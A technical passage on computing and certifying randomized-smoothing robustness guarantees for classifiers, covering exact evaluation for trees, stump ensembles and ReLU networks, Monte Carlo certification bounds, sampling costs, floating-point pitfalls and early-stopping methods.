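A decision tree tests one feature at a time, such as whether u_3 is above 0.7, and returns the class stored at the leaf the input reaches. The tests on the way to a leaf confine each feature to an interval, so the inputs that reach the leaf form a box. Branch and bound had to search for boxes on which the classifier returns one class, but in a tree each leaf already defines one.

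As with any box, the probability of a leaf is a product. If the path confines feature i to the interval from l_i to h_i, then

P(leaf) = ∏ [Φ((h_i − x_i)/σ) − Φ((l_i − x_i)/σ)],

with one factor for each feature on the path. (The version in Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, has Φ⁻¹ by mistake.) Adding up the leaves of class A gives p_A, at a cost of at most the number of leaves times the depth of the tree.

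Suppose a tree returns class 1 if u_1 > 0.3 and u_2 ≤ 0.7, and class 0 otherwise. At x = (0.8, 0.2) with σ = 0.5, each condition holds with probability Φ(1) = 0.841, so p_1 = 0.708 and the certified radius is 0.27. The nearest point where the prediction of g changes is 0.32 away.

For some trees, one can also compute the true distance. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) considers trees with yes-or-no features, each used at most once per tree, and noise that changes features at random. The probability of class 1 at a node is the average of the probabilities at its two branches, weighted by the chance of taking each. An attacker who may change r features must divide these changes among the node's own feature, the left branch and the right branch. Because the branches share no features, a program can find the worst division by working from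 the leaves upwards. The result is the exact robustness of g, whereas a certificate computed from p_A alone must allow for every classifier with that p_A.

### Why adding trees together is hard

People rarely use a single tree. Random forests and boosted trees add the scores of many trees, and the boxes of different trees overlap. Two trees with 100 leaves each can produce 10,000 combinations of leaves, and ten such trees can produce 10^20.

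The clause construction from the hardness proof shows that an algorithm is unlikely to evaluate every majority vote of trees exactly in polynomial time. A tree with two questions can check a clause such as "z_1 or z_2". If an ensemble has one such tree for each of m clauses and m − 1 trees that always vote 0, the majority votes 1 exactly when every clause holds, so p_1 is the share of satisfying assignments. Counting satisfying assignments is #P-hard even with two literals per clause.

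In this construction, many trees split on the same feature. If no two trees share a feature, their outputs under the noise are independent, and the problem becomes much easier. Ensembles of decision stumps, which are trees with a single split, can always be rewritten so that no two trees share a feature.

### Stump ensembles, step by step

A stump returns one value if its feature is above a threshold and another if it isn't. Horváth and colleagues take the average of M stumps with values between 0 and 1, and the ensemble returns class 1 if this average exceeds 0.5. Their method computes p_1 as follows:

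1. Group the stumps by feature and add up each group. The sum is a step function of one feature, which they call a meta-stump. A group of three stumps gives at most four steps.
2. Find the probability of each step, which is a difference of two values of Φ. The meta-stumps depend on separate coordinates, so their outputs are independent.
3. Start a table of possible total scores, with probability 1 at a total of 0. Take the meta-stumps one at a time. For each total t already in the table and each step with value v and probability p, add p times the probability of t to the entry for t + v.
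4. After the last meta-stump, add up the probabilities of all totals above M/2.

This is dynamic programming, which saves work by storing the results of smaller problems. Here it merges all combinations with the same total. This only helps if there are few distinct totals, so Horváth and colleagues first round every stump value to a grid, normally in steps of 0.01. With 500 stumps there are then at most 50,001 totals. If every stump has its own feature, the computation takes about 25 million multiplications, even though there are 2^500 combinations of outputs. The number of multiplications grows roughly with the square of the number of stumps.

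Fast exact evaluation requires some restriction on the values. If each stump adds its own weight with probability one half, p_1 is the fraction of subsets of the weights that sum to more than a threshold. Counting these subsets is a version of the knapsack problem and is #P-complete when the weights can have many digits.

Take three stumps on separate features that vote 1 with probabilities 0.8413, 0.6915 and 0.3085. The table of totals develops like this:

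| Votes for class 1 | After one stump | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.159 | 0.049 | 0.034 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.369 | 0.270 |
| 2 | – | 0.582 | 0.516 |
| 3 | – | – | 0.179 |

The entry of 0.516, for example, is 0.582 × 0.6915 + 0.369 × 0.3085. Two or three votes make a majority, so p_1 = 0.696 and the certified radius is 0.51σ. The three vote probabilities are Φ(1), Φ(0.5) and Φ(−0.5), so the second feature is only 0.5σ from its threshold. Moving it that far would change f's answer, so in this case the certified radius of g is slightly larger than the distance at which f fails.

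The result is exact for the rounded ensemble, which is the base classifier the user deploys, so rounding does not weaken the guarantee. Rounding moves the average score by at most 0.005, and finer grids make little difference. For the task of separating handwritten 1s from 5s, the average certified radius was 2.120 with 100 steps and 2.126 with 10,000. But with five steps or fewer, the classifier returned the same class for every image.

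### How well smoothed stumps perform

Horváth and colleagues measured certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a given length. The table compares their results with those Wang and others reported in 2020 for a method that bounds the worst case of an unsmoothed stump ensemble.

| Task | Radius | Wang and others | Smoothed stumps | With boosting |
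|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 0.7 | 60.6% | 75.2% | 82.5% |
| Two kinds of shoe (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.4 | 51.5% | 81.2% | 84.5% |
| Digits 1 and 5 (MNIST) | 0.8 | 63.4% | 91.6% | 96.3% |
| Digits 2 and 6 (MNIST) | 0.8 | 23.0% | 89.6% | 89.6% |

The two groups trained their ensembles differently, so exact smoothing is only part of the reason for these gaps. The breast cancer figures are less reliable than the others because that data set is small. Horváth and colleagues repeated the unboosted experiment on five different splits of the data, and certified accuracy at radius 1 averaged 15.5% with a standard deviation of 21.5 points. On the image tasks, the standard deviations were below one point.

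Boosting adds new stumps or ensembles that concentrate on the inputs the current model fails to certify. On the image tasks, the final classifier is a weighted vote of 20 smoothed ensembles. Its radius is the largest at which ensembles with more than half the total weight are all certified for the same class.

The comparison with sampling is cleaner because both methods use the same ensemble. For the digits 1 and 5 with σ = 0.5, exact evaluation certified 79.0% of images at radius 1.5, and sampling with 100,000 draws per image certified 78.1%. At radius 2, exact evaluation certified 65.3% and sampling certified none, because the limited number of draws limits the radius that sampling can certify. The average radius was about a third larger with exact evaluation (2.16 against 1.63).

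Certifying all 2,000 or so test images of the digits 2 and 6 with an ensemble of more than 500 stumps took only about 1.2 seconds on one graphics card in single precision, and 3 seconds in double precision.

Numerical precision matters because large radii depend on tiny error probabilities. The largest double-precision number below 1 is about 1 − 10^−16, which corresponds to a radius of 8.2σ. For the digits 1 and 5 with σ = 0.25, certified accuracy was 82.8% at radius 1.5 (6σ) and zero at radius 2 (8σ). This drop is probably due to floating-point arithmetic rather than the classifier. A program could avoid it by adding up the small probability of the other class directly instead of subtracting from 1.

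Exact probabilities also help in training. For each possible threshold, the program computes the chance that each training example lands on either side after noise is added, then chooses the threshold and the two stump values that best fit these chances. On the breast cancer data with σ = 1, this gave an average radius of 0.675, compared with 0.567 for stumps trained on randomly drawn noisy copies and 0.356 for stumps trained on clean data.

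The method can also handle categorical features, such as a person's occupation, without adding noise to them. It assumes that an attacker can change up to r of these features. It finds the r changes that move the total furthest towards the wrong class and shifts the whole table of totals by that amount. On US census data with a radius of 0.5 for the numerical features, certified accuracy (averaged over the two classes) was 68.1% with no categorical changes and 53.9% with one.

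### Average scores of a one-layer ReLU network

For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, hard smoothing requires a sum over activation patterns, but the average score has a simple formula. Before ReLU, a hidden unit with weights w and constant b has the value μ + sZ, where μ = w·x + b, s = σ‖w‖ and Z is a standard Gaussian number. The average of ReLU(μ + sZ) counts only the outcomes where Z > −μ/s. Over these outcomes, μ contributes μΦ(μ/s) and sZ contributes sφ(μ/s), so

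E[ReLU(μ + sZ)] = μΦ(μ/s) + sφ(μ/s).

The average score of a class is the sum of these values, each multiplied by the unit's output weight, plus a constant. Computing it takes one short formula per hidden unit. Correlations between units don't affect it, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. But the probability that a class has the highest score depends on how the units vary together.

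Adel Bibi and others published this result in 2018. In *Network Moments*, Alfadly, Bibi and colleagues (2020) extended it to the variance of each score for any Gaussian input, and described the full distribution of the scores as much harder to find. In *Convergence Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks under Gaussian Input Masking*, Kolomyaki, Liao and colleagues (2026) multiply the inputs by Gaussian noise instead of adding it. They use the same formula and confirm it by simulation.

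The earlier network, with score relu(x_1) + relu(x_2) − 1, has an average score of 2φ(0) − 1 = −0.20 at the origin when σ = 1, so both soft and hard smoothing return "negative" there. At (0.25, 0.25) the average score is +0.07, so soft smoothing returns "positive", while hard smoothing still returns "negative".

The usual certificate does not cover these averages. In *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) prove the guarantee for scores between two fixed limits, a and b. In the worst case, the score equals a on one side of a flat boundary and b on the other. If there is no upper limit, a very high score in a very unlikely region can dominate the average. Suppose a score is about 350,000 at points more than 5σ from x in some direction and zero elsewhere, so that its average at x is 0.1. Moving the centre by 0.5σ in that direction makes the region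 12 times as likely and raises the average to 1.2. With higher scores further out, even a tiny movement can change the average by any amount.

Softmax would bound the scores, but the average of a softmax has no such formula. Capping each hidden unit at 1 also bounds the scores. A capped unit computes ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1), so its average is the difference of two known values. The soft certificate is then exact and quick to compute, but it may be weak because the range of possible scores widens with every unit. For example, a two-class network with 100 capped units, half with an output weight of 0.1 and half with −0.1, has a score between −5 and 5. An average score of 1 is 60% of the way from the lower limit to the upper, so it counts as a probability of 0.6 and certifies a radius of only 0.25σ.

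With a second hidden layer, the formula is no longer exact because the first layer's outputs are not Gaussian.

### Noise with few outcomes

All the methods so far restrict the base classifier. Exact evaluation is also possible with an arbitrary deep network if the noise has few enough possible values for a program to try them all. Levine and Feizi (2021) use such noise in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* for perturbations measured in the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates.

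Their noise coarsens each pixel value instead of adding to it. For pixel i, draw a splitting point s_i uniformly between 0 and 2λ, where λ sets the noise level and is at least 0.5. If s_i is below 1, it cuts the range from 0 to 1 in two, and the network receives the midpoint of the part that contains x_i. A pixel of 0.8 becomes 0.8 if the cut is at 0.6, and 0.45 if the cut is at 0.9. If s_i is 1 or more, the network receives 0.5 and learns nothing about that pixel. (For smaller λ, the range has several cuts.)

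Changing pixel i by δ_i affects the network's input only if the cut falls between the old and new values, which has probability |δ_i|/(2λ). The probability that the input changes at all is at most the sum of these, ‖δ‖₁/(2λ), so no class probability can change by more than that. The prediction therefore stays the same within an ℓ1 radius of λ(p_A − p_B).

Adding up the probabilities this way is valid even if the cuts in different pixels depend on each other. Levine and Feizi therefore draw a single random number and add a fixed offset to it for each pixel, wrapping round at 2λ. Standard images have pixel values in steps of 1/255, so only 2λ × 255 values of the random number have to be considered. With λ = 6.06, running the network about 3,090 times gives every class probability exactly. If the cuts were independent, a CIFAR-10 image would require about 3,090^3072 runs.

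The same trick fails with additive noise. In Levine and Feizi's counterexample, f returns 1 if the first coordinate exceeds the second by more than 0.4, and both coordinates receive the same noise. The noise cancels in the difference, so f always returns 1 at (0.8, 0.2) and never at (0.6, 0.4). The probability that f returns 1 therefore drops from 1 to 0 over an ℓ1 distance of 0.4. Their example uses uniform noise, but shared Gaussian noise would cancel in the same way, so the trick can't simplify ordinary Gaussian smoothing either.

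On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi certified 36% of images at an ℓ1 radius of 4, compared with 27% for the best earlier method, which sampled additive uniform noise. At the highest noise level, a certificate took 0.41 seconds instead of 13.44. Exact evaluation explains most of the accuracy gain at moderate noise levels. At high noise levels, most of the gain comes from the splitting noise itself. A network can learn from it more easily because it has to ignore only the value 0.5, while large additive noise produces a wide range of uninformative values.

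However, this guarantee is in the ℓ1 norm rather than the Euclidean norm. An ℓ1 radius of 4 covers a change of 4/255 to each of 255 pixel values. But a perturbation spread evenly over all 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ1 length about 55 times its Euclidean length, so an ℓ1 radius of 4 guarantees a Euclidean radius of only 0.07. Levine and Feizi left open whether a similar construction exists for other norms. They mention one deterministic method for the Euclidean norm, by Kao and others, whose running time is exponential in the dimension. To make it practical, Kao and others smooth only a low-dimensional layer inside the network and use other methods to limit how much the earlier layers can amplify a perturbation.

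Enumeration also works against some attacks that completely corrupt part of the data, such as a sticker placed on an image. According to Levine and Feizi, such defences make a fixed number of base classifications, arranged so that the corrupted part can affect only a limited fraction of them.

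## How does sampling replace the integral, and what does it cost?

Almost every published certificate for a smoothed deep network relies on Monte Carlo sampling, which runs f on n noisy copies of x and estimates p_c as the share that f assigns to class c.

### Why the number of inputs drops out

Each run either returns class c or doesn't, so the count of hits behaves like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p_c. The typical error of the share (its standard error) is

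√(p_c(1 − p_c)/n),

which is largest at p_c = 1/2 and therefore never exceeds 0.5/√n. The input dimension d doesn't appear in this formula, so it has no effect on the number of draws needed. With 100 draws the standard error is at most 0.05, and with 100,000 it is at most 0.0016.

The drawback is that sampling converges slowly. Each additional decimal digit of accuracy takes 100 times as many draws, so a standard error of one in a million could take 250 billion draws. The error is smaller when p_c is close to 1, which helps with certification. At p_c = 0.99, 100,000 draws give a standard error of 0.0003.

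### Predicting a class

Cohen and colleagues published two sampling algorithms, PREDICT for the class g(x) and CERTIFY for the radius. PREDICT works as follows:

1. Draw n noisy copies of x and count how often f returns each class.
2. Take the two most frequent classes and ignore the rest.
3. Compute how likely a split at least this uneven would be if the two classes were equally probable, as with a fair coin.
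4. If this likelihood is at most α, return the more frequent class. Otherwise abstain, meaning return no class at all.

With α = 0.001 and 100 draws that all go to two classes, PREDICT returns a class if the split is 67 to 33 but abstains if it is 66 to 34. The probability that PREDICT returns a class other than g(x) is at most α. A test of this kind normally requires choosing the two classes before seeing the counts, but a 2019 theorem by Hung and Fithian shows that it remains valid for the two classes with the highest counts.

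The number of draws needed depends on the gap Δ = p_A − p_B. Each draw adds 1 to the lead of class A with probability p_A and subtracts 1 with probability p_B. After n draws the lead averages nΔ, and its standard deviation is at most √n. At α = 0.001 the lead has to be about 3.3 standard deviations, so nΔ must reach about 3.3√n, which gives

n ≈ 11/Δ².

PREDICT returns a class roughly half the time with about 1,100 draws if the two classes' probabilities differ by 0.1, about 110,000 if they differ by 0.01, and about 11 million if they differ by 0.001. If the two classes are exactly tied, PREDICT almost always abstains, no matter how many draws it uses.

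Such near-ties are uncommon on ordinary photographs. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, PREDICT abstained on 12% of images with 100 draws, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. The share of images it classified correctly rose only from 65% to 69%, because most of the images it abstained on at 100 draws were ones that g misclassifies.

### Certifying a radius

CERTIFY needs a lower bound on p_A as well as a class:

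1. Draw n₀ = 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Draw n = 100,000 fresh copies and count the number k that f assigns to the candidate.
3. Compute a lower bound on the candidate's probability that is correct with confidence 1 − α, where α = 0.001.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate with the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

Step 3 uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, published in 1934. The chance of seeing k or more hits in n draws falls as the candidate's probability p falls, and the bound is the value of p at which this chance equals α. The bound exceeds the true probability only when the count is unusually high, which happens with probability at most α. Software computes the bound as the α-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) applies the same two batches and the same formula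 to perceptual hashes, which are short codes for recognising altered copies of an image.

Suppose σ = 0.5 and the candidate gets 99,000 hits in 100,000 draws. The bound is then 0.98899, Φ⁻¹ of this is 2.290, and the certified radius is 1.145. If the true p_A is 0.99, exact evaluation would give 1.163, so sampling loses less than 2% of the radius. With fewer draws and the same share of hits, the loss is larger:

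| Draws | Hits | Lower bound on p_A | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 0.911 | 0.675 |
| 1,000 | 990 | 0.976 | 0.989 |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 0.9865 | 1.106 |
| 100,000 | 99,000 | 0.9890 | 1.145 |
| Exact value | – | 0.99 | 1.163 |

By comparison, greater confidence shortens the radius only slightly. With 100,000 draws, lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces it from 1.145 to 1.135.

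### Why CERTIFY draws two batches

The Clopper–Pearson formula assumes that the class was fixed before the draws. A class chosen because it was the most frequent in a batch tends to be overrepresented in that batch. For example, if 1,000 classes are equally likely, the most frequent one in 100 draws will usually appear two or three times, which gives an estimate of 2% or 3% when the true probability is 0.1%.

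That bias would not produce a certificate, because the share is far below one half, but a smaller bias of the same kind can. Suppose two classes each have probability exactly 1/2, so no positive radius is valid. If the same batch is used to pick the top class and bound its probability, an unusually high count for either class gives a false certificate, and the failure rate is about 2α. If a separate first batch picks the class, only an unusually high count for that class in the second batch gives a false certificate, and the failure rate is at most α.

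The first batch can be small because a wrong choice of class rarely leads to a false certificate. If the chosen class has probability below one half, the lower bound from the second batch will almost always be below one half too, and CERTIFY abstains. A false certificate is possible only if that bound exceeds the class's true probability, so the total failure rate is still at most α.

The number n in the formula must also include every draw. Khilji and colleagues audited the released code of AuditVotes, a smoothing method that filters out low-confidence predictions, and found that it computes the binomial bound from the number of draws kept, not the total number drawn. The code therefore bounds a share of the kept inputs, which the radius theorem doesn't cover in general. Counting each discarded draw as a miss would make the bound valid.

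### What the 1 − α guarantee covers

For a fixed input, the probability over the noise draws that CERTIFY returns a false class or too large a radius is at most α. This bound counts all runs, including those where CERTIFY abstains, so the fraction of returned certificates that are false can exceed α. For example, if α = 0.001 and every input has two classes exactly tied, CERTIFY would return a certificate for at most one in a thousand inputs, and all of those certificates would be false.

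The guarantee also does not cover repeated attempts. If a user runs CERTIFY 1,000 times on one input and keeps the largest radius, the chance that at least one run overestimated the radius can be as high as 63%.

Some certificates on a test set may be wrong, so Cohen and colleagues call the measured share of certified images "approximate" certified accuracy and derive a correction for it. Of 500 ImageNet images, their smoothed classifier got 49% right with a certified radius of at least 0.5. The correction gives 99% confidence that at least 48.2% are truly robust at that radius. It assumes independent noise for each image. If a program reuses noise across images, the failure rate for each image is still α, but the failures may occur together.

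A certificate can be correct even when the predicted class is wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a classifier that returns the same class with probability 0.75 for every input. This classifier is useless, yet every input receives a certificate of radius 0.67σ. They also stress that an image an attacker has already altered can receive a certificate, so a certificate alone doesn't show whether the input has been attacked.

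This is right, but a certificate is still useful if one knows a limit on the attacker's perturbation. Distance is symmetric, so if the certified radius around the received image exceeds that limit, the original image lies inside the ball and g gives it the same class. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* describes the standard use, in which a system certifies each image it receives, altered or not, and abstains if the radius is too small. An attacker then can't change a right answer to a wrong one, though g may have been wrong on the original image.

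### The cap on the radius

Suppose f returns class A everywhere, so that p_A = 1 and the true radius is infinite. All n draws then agree. If the true probability were p, this would happen with probability pⁿ, and setting pⁿ = α gives the Clopper–Pearson bound

p = α^(1/n).

The radius can therefore never exceed σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)), however robust the classifier is. For α = 0.001 this gives:

| Draws | Bound if all agree | Largest possible radius |
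|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

With n draws, the bound falls short of 1 by about 6.9/n. Because the tail of a Gaussian is so thin, taking ten times as many draws adds less than one σ to the radius, and each further tenfold increase adds less than the one before. By this formula, a radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 draws and 5σ takes 24 million. Cohen and colleagues give a lower figure for 4σ, roughly 100,000.

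In their CIFAR-10 results with σ = 0.25, certified accuracy is 25% at radius 0.75 and zero at radius 1, because the cap is 0.95. The cap is also why sampling certified none of the stump ensembles' images at radius 2. A higher σ raises the cap but makes the images harder to classify.

### Time and draws

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified images on a single consumer graphics card, using 100,000 draws per image. Each image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 with a 110-layer network and 110 seconds on ImageNet with a 50-layer network. Using the ImageNet figure, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues calculate in *RRISE* (2026) that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take more than 1,500 hours on that card. At the ImageNet speed, the 24 million draws needed for a radius of 5σ would take over seven hours for one image.

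Later work has used anywhere from 100 to 100,000 draws per input, according to a survey of the literature up to 2022 by Maho and colleagues. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* gives 10,000 to 100,000 as typical for tight bounds. It reports that standard smoothing with 100,000 draws takes 9.8 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 123.5 seconds on ImageNet. The draws are independent, so they can run in parallel, but a small device has few processors to run them on. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a single-board computer, certifying one CIFAR-10 image took 691 seconds even with SqueezeNet, a compact network.

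*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* uses only 2,000 draws, 50 to choose the class and 1,950 to certify it. With σ = 0.5, this was enough to certify 70% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.14. A radius that small only requires p_A to be above 0.61, which is easy to establish with 1,950 draws. At α = 0.001, the same budget cannot certify a radius above 2.69σ. Other methods use fewer draws by adapting the number to each input or by using better confidence bounds.

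### An attacker can exploit the sampling error

The certificate applies to the ideal g, but users get answers from a program that approximates g by sampling. Within the certified radius, g's predicted class never changes, but p_A may fall almost to one half, where a program that draws few samples becomes unreliable.

With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, as before, the radius is 1.163. In the worst case, a perturbation of length 1.1 lowers p_A to 0.55. g still returns A, but PREDICT with 100 draws needs 67 hits and would abstain about 99% of the time. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can force abstention this way, and they suggest certifying a smaller radius within which class A keeps a margin over the others. In this example, p_A stays above 0.8 for perturbations up to length 0.74, and at 0.8 PREDICT almost always answers. Drawing more copies also helps. With 10,000 draws, PREDICT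 would practically never abstain, even at p_A = 0.55.

Forced abstention matters because something else, such as a slower system or a person, must then handle the input. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) shows how an attacker could overload this fallback. Adding 1% of poisoned examples to the training data planted a hidden trigger that, when present in the inputs, lowered the share that could be certified by up to 95 percentage points. The paper tested certifiers that propagate bounds through the network, not smoothing, but its argument about the fallback applies to any system that abstains.

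A system that skips the test and returns the majority class has a worse problem, because at p_A = 0.55 the majority of 100 draws is wrong about 13% of the time, even where the certificate rules out any change in g. A deployment that certifies with 100,000 draws but predicts with only 100 is therefore less reliable than its certificates imply.

Against some attacks, however, using fewer draws helps. Maho and colleagues attacked a smoothed 50-layer network on 200 ImageNet images with three methods that use only the returned class, allowing up to 2,000 queries. The perturbations these attacks found were at least 30 times longer than the certified radii, and the attacks did worse when the classifier used fewer draws. All three use binary search to locate the boundary between two classes, and fewer draws make the returned class less consistent, which causes errors in the search. This protection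 depends on the attacker not having the network's weights. An attacker who has them can estimate p_A offline with as many draws as needed, then submit an input where p_A is close to one half.

The noise must also be unpredictable. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* assumes that the program draws new noise for every query and that the attacker doesn't know it in advance. If a server used the same 100 noise vectors for every query and an attacker learned them, the majority vote would be a deterministic function of the input. The attacker could then search for an input that makes the vote wrong. The confidence level would no longer apply, because it assumes that the input doesn't depend on the noise.

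### Rounding errors can break the proof

The radius theorem concerns real numbers, but computers store a limited number of digits. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, constructed a classifier for which the resulting rounding makes the certificate false. The classifier takes a single pixel value x and computes (x − a) + a, where a = 210/255. It returns class 1 if the result is exactly x and class 0 if rounding has changed it.

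Suppose, for example, that a computer keeps three significant digits and a = 0.824. Near −0.823, the available noise values are 0.001 apart, so adding noise to a can produce 0.001 or 0.002 but never 0.00123. Adding noise to 0 can produce 0.00123. If the classifier receives 0.00123, it subtracts 0.824, which gives −0.823 after rounding, then adds 0.824 back and gets 0.001. This differs from 0.00123, so the original pixel value was not a.

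With ordinary computer arithmetic and σ = 0.5, practically every noisy copy of the input a gives class 1. From 100,000 draws, the Clopper–Pearson bound certifies a radius of 1.9 around a. The input 0 is within that radius, at a distance of 0.82, but only 46% of its noisy copies give class 1, so the smoothed classifier returns class 0 there.

The proof of the theorem relies on the overlap between the noise distributions around two nearby inputs. Most of the overlap at a single pixel remains after rounding, but a classifier can combine the evidence from thousands of pixels. Voráček and Hein consider a CIFAR-10 image that is not too dark and a second image that differs from it by at most 2/255 at each position. They choose the second so that, at half or more of the 3,072 positions, at most 99% of the noisy values of the first could also have come from the second. The probability that an entire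 noisy copy of the first image could have come from the second is then at most 0.99^1536, or about 2 × 10⁻⁷. Among 100,000 noisy copies of the first image, there is probably none that could have come from the second, so the sample contains almost no information about how f classifies noisy copies of the second image.

They used this to design a classifier with 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with the ten classes merged into two. Yet every image has an adversarial example within distance 1. A dishonest company could hide such a classifier inside a normal one to obtain false certificates on a test set it knows in advance. But rounding made almost no difference to the certified accuracy of the ordinary trained networks they tested.

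Exact certificates have rounding problems too. For a two-class linear classifier, the certified radius is the distance to the boundary, and the computed distance can be slightly too long. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, found adversarial examples within the computed radius for more than half of their random linear classifiers, when they also measured the perturbations in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) reports false certificates from a program that makes no rounding errors itself, because the network it certifies makes them. Smoothing avoids this particular problem because its theorem holds for any f, so f can be the function that the computer actually evaluates, rounding included. Smoothing does require that f's output not depend on earlier calls. Voráček and Hein mention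 a program that returns 0 for its first million calls and 1 afterwards, for which sampling would certify anything.

Their repair removes the rounding from the addition of noise:

1. Put a rounding step in front of f, so that f sees only pixel values that are whole multiples of 1/255, within a wide fixed range. The rounding becomes part of the base classifier.
2. Each noisy pixel now has a finite number of possible values. Compute the probability of each one in advance, using software that can work to any number of digits.
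3. Draw a random 64-bit whole number for each pixel and use a table of thresholds to turn it into noise, in whole steps of 1/255. The program adds this to the pixel value exactly, then cuts the result off at the ends of the range.

The thresholds still have finite precision, but for 100,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet-sized image, the probability that every pixel value is drawn correctly exceeds 0.999996. In the one-pixel example, the repaired method certifies a radius of 0.6, which is valid because the other point is 0.82 away.

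The repair takes almost no extra time if the program draws the noise once and reuses it for all test images. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image with 100,000 draws took 9.87 seconds this way, compared with 9.82 seconds without the repair. With new noise for each image, it took 31.7 seconds. The method works directly for inputs with a fixed set of values, such as images, and is more complicated for real-valued data.

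Sampling also assumes a source of fair random bits. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) demonstrates two attacks on randomized smoothing in which an attacker tampers with the random number generator to change the distribution of the noise. The standard NIST tests for random number generators, at their default settings, did not detect the tampering.

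## How can fewer samples give the same guarantee?

CERTIFY draws 100,000 noisy copies of every image, easy or hard. Park and colleagues list three ways to use fewer: stopping once the answer is settled, choosing the number of samples separately for each input, and reusing results from a related network. Unlike learned predictors, all three still run a network on noisy copies of each input. Tighter bounds and a steadier base classifier also help because they give a larger radius from the same number of samples.

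### A bound that uses the whole error budget

The Clopper–Pearson lower bound is allowed to exceed the true probability with a chance of at most α, but it usually does so less often, so it is lower than necessary. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) gives an example with two draws and α = 0.05. The bound is 0 after no hits, 0.025 after one and 0.224 after two. If the true probability is 0.5, the bound never exceeds it, so the failure rate is 0 instead of the allowed 5%.

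Voráček's remedy is to add a little randomness. After counting k hits, the program draws a number W uniformly between 0 and 1 and takes as its bound the value of p that solves

P(more than k hits) + W × P(exactly k hits) = α.

With W = 1 this is the ordinary bound, and smaller values of W raise it. After two hits in the example, the equation is Wp² = 0.05, so the bound exceeds 0.5 when W is below 0.2. If p is 0.5, two hits have probability 0.25, so the probability of getting both two hits and a W below 0.2 is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, which is exactly α. Voráček proves that no other valid lower bound rules out values that are too low more often.

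On CIFAR-10 the improvement is mainly at the largest radii. A drawback is that two runs with identical counts can give different radii. The user must also draw W only once, because redrawing it until the radius looks good would break the guarantee.

### Stopping early

Often we only need to know whether the radius reaches some target. With σ = 0.5, a target of 0.64 requires p_A to be at least 0.9. If a program plans 66 draws and all of them return class A, the Clopper–Pearson bound already exceeds 0.9, so 100,000 draws are unnecessary for this target.

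Recomputing the bound after every draw and stopping as soon as it passes 0.9 raises the failure rate, because every check is another chance to be wrong. With α = 0.001, checking at 10,000 draws and again at 100,000 can raise the failure rate to almost 0.002. If p_A is exactly 0.9 and there is no limit on the number of draws, the program will eventually report a bound above 0.9. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, by which the error of a running average, measured in standard errors, eventually exceeds any fixed level.

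*Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) solves this by fixing the checks in advance. Its program uses stages of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 fresh draws, and each stage may fail with probability α/4. Dividing α among several tests in this way is called the Bonferroni correction. The last stage uses 120,000 draws rather than 100,000 to make up for its smaller share of α. A second test abandons the image early if an upper bound on p_A shows that the target is probably out of reach.

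For one network on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25 and a target radius of 0.25, this took about a twentieth of the usual draws, and the first 100 draws were enough to settle 75% of the images. At a target radius of 0.75, it took about a sixth of the usual draws, a smaller saving because certifying a larger radius requires proving a higher p_A.

Voráček goes further with a confidence sequence, which gives an interval after every draw such that, with probability at least 1 − α, all the intervals contain the true value. The program can then stop at any time, for any reason. One construction computes a new bound only at 2, 4, 8, 16 draws and so on, and allows the k-th bound an error probability of α/(k(k + 1)). These probabilities (α/2, α/6, α/12 and so on) add up to α. Between updates, the last bound still holds.

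The other construction comes from gambling. Each candidate value p has its own game, which would be fair if p were the true probability. The player starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each draw, stakes a fraction q on a hit and the rest on a miss, where q is an estimate from the earlier draws. A hit multiplies the wealth by q/p and a miss multiplies it by (1 − q)/(1 − p). In a fair game, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α, so the program rules out p once the wealth reaches that level. The bets don't depend on p, so the same ones work for every candidate. If every draw returns A, this method rules out 0.9 after 93 draws. A single planned test needs only 66, but the program must choose that number beforehand.

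After t draws, the width of the first kind of sequence is at most a constant times

√((log(1/α) + log log t)/t).

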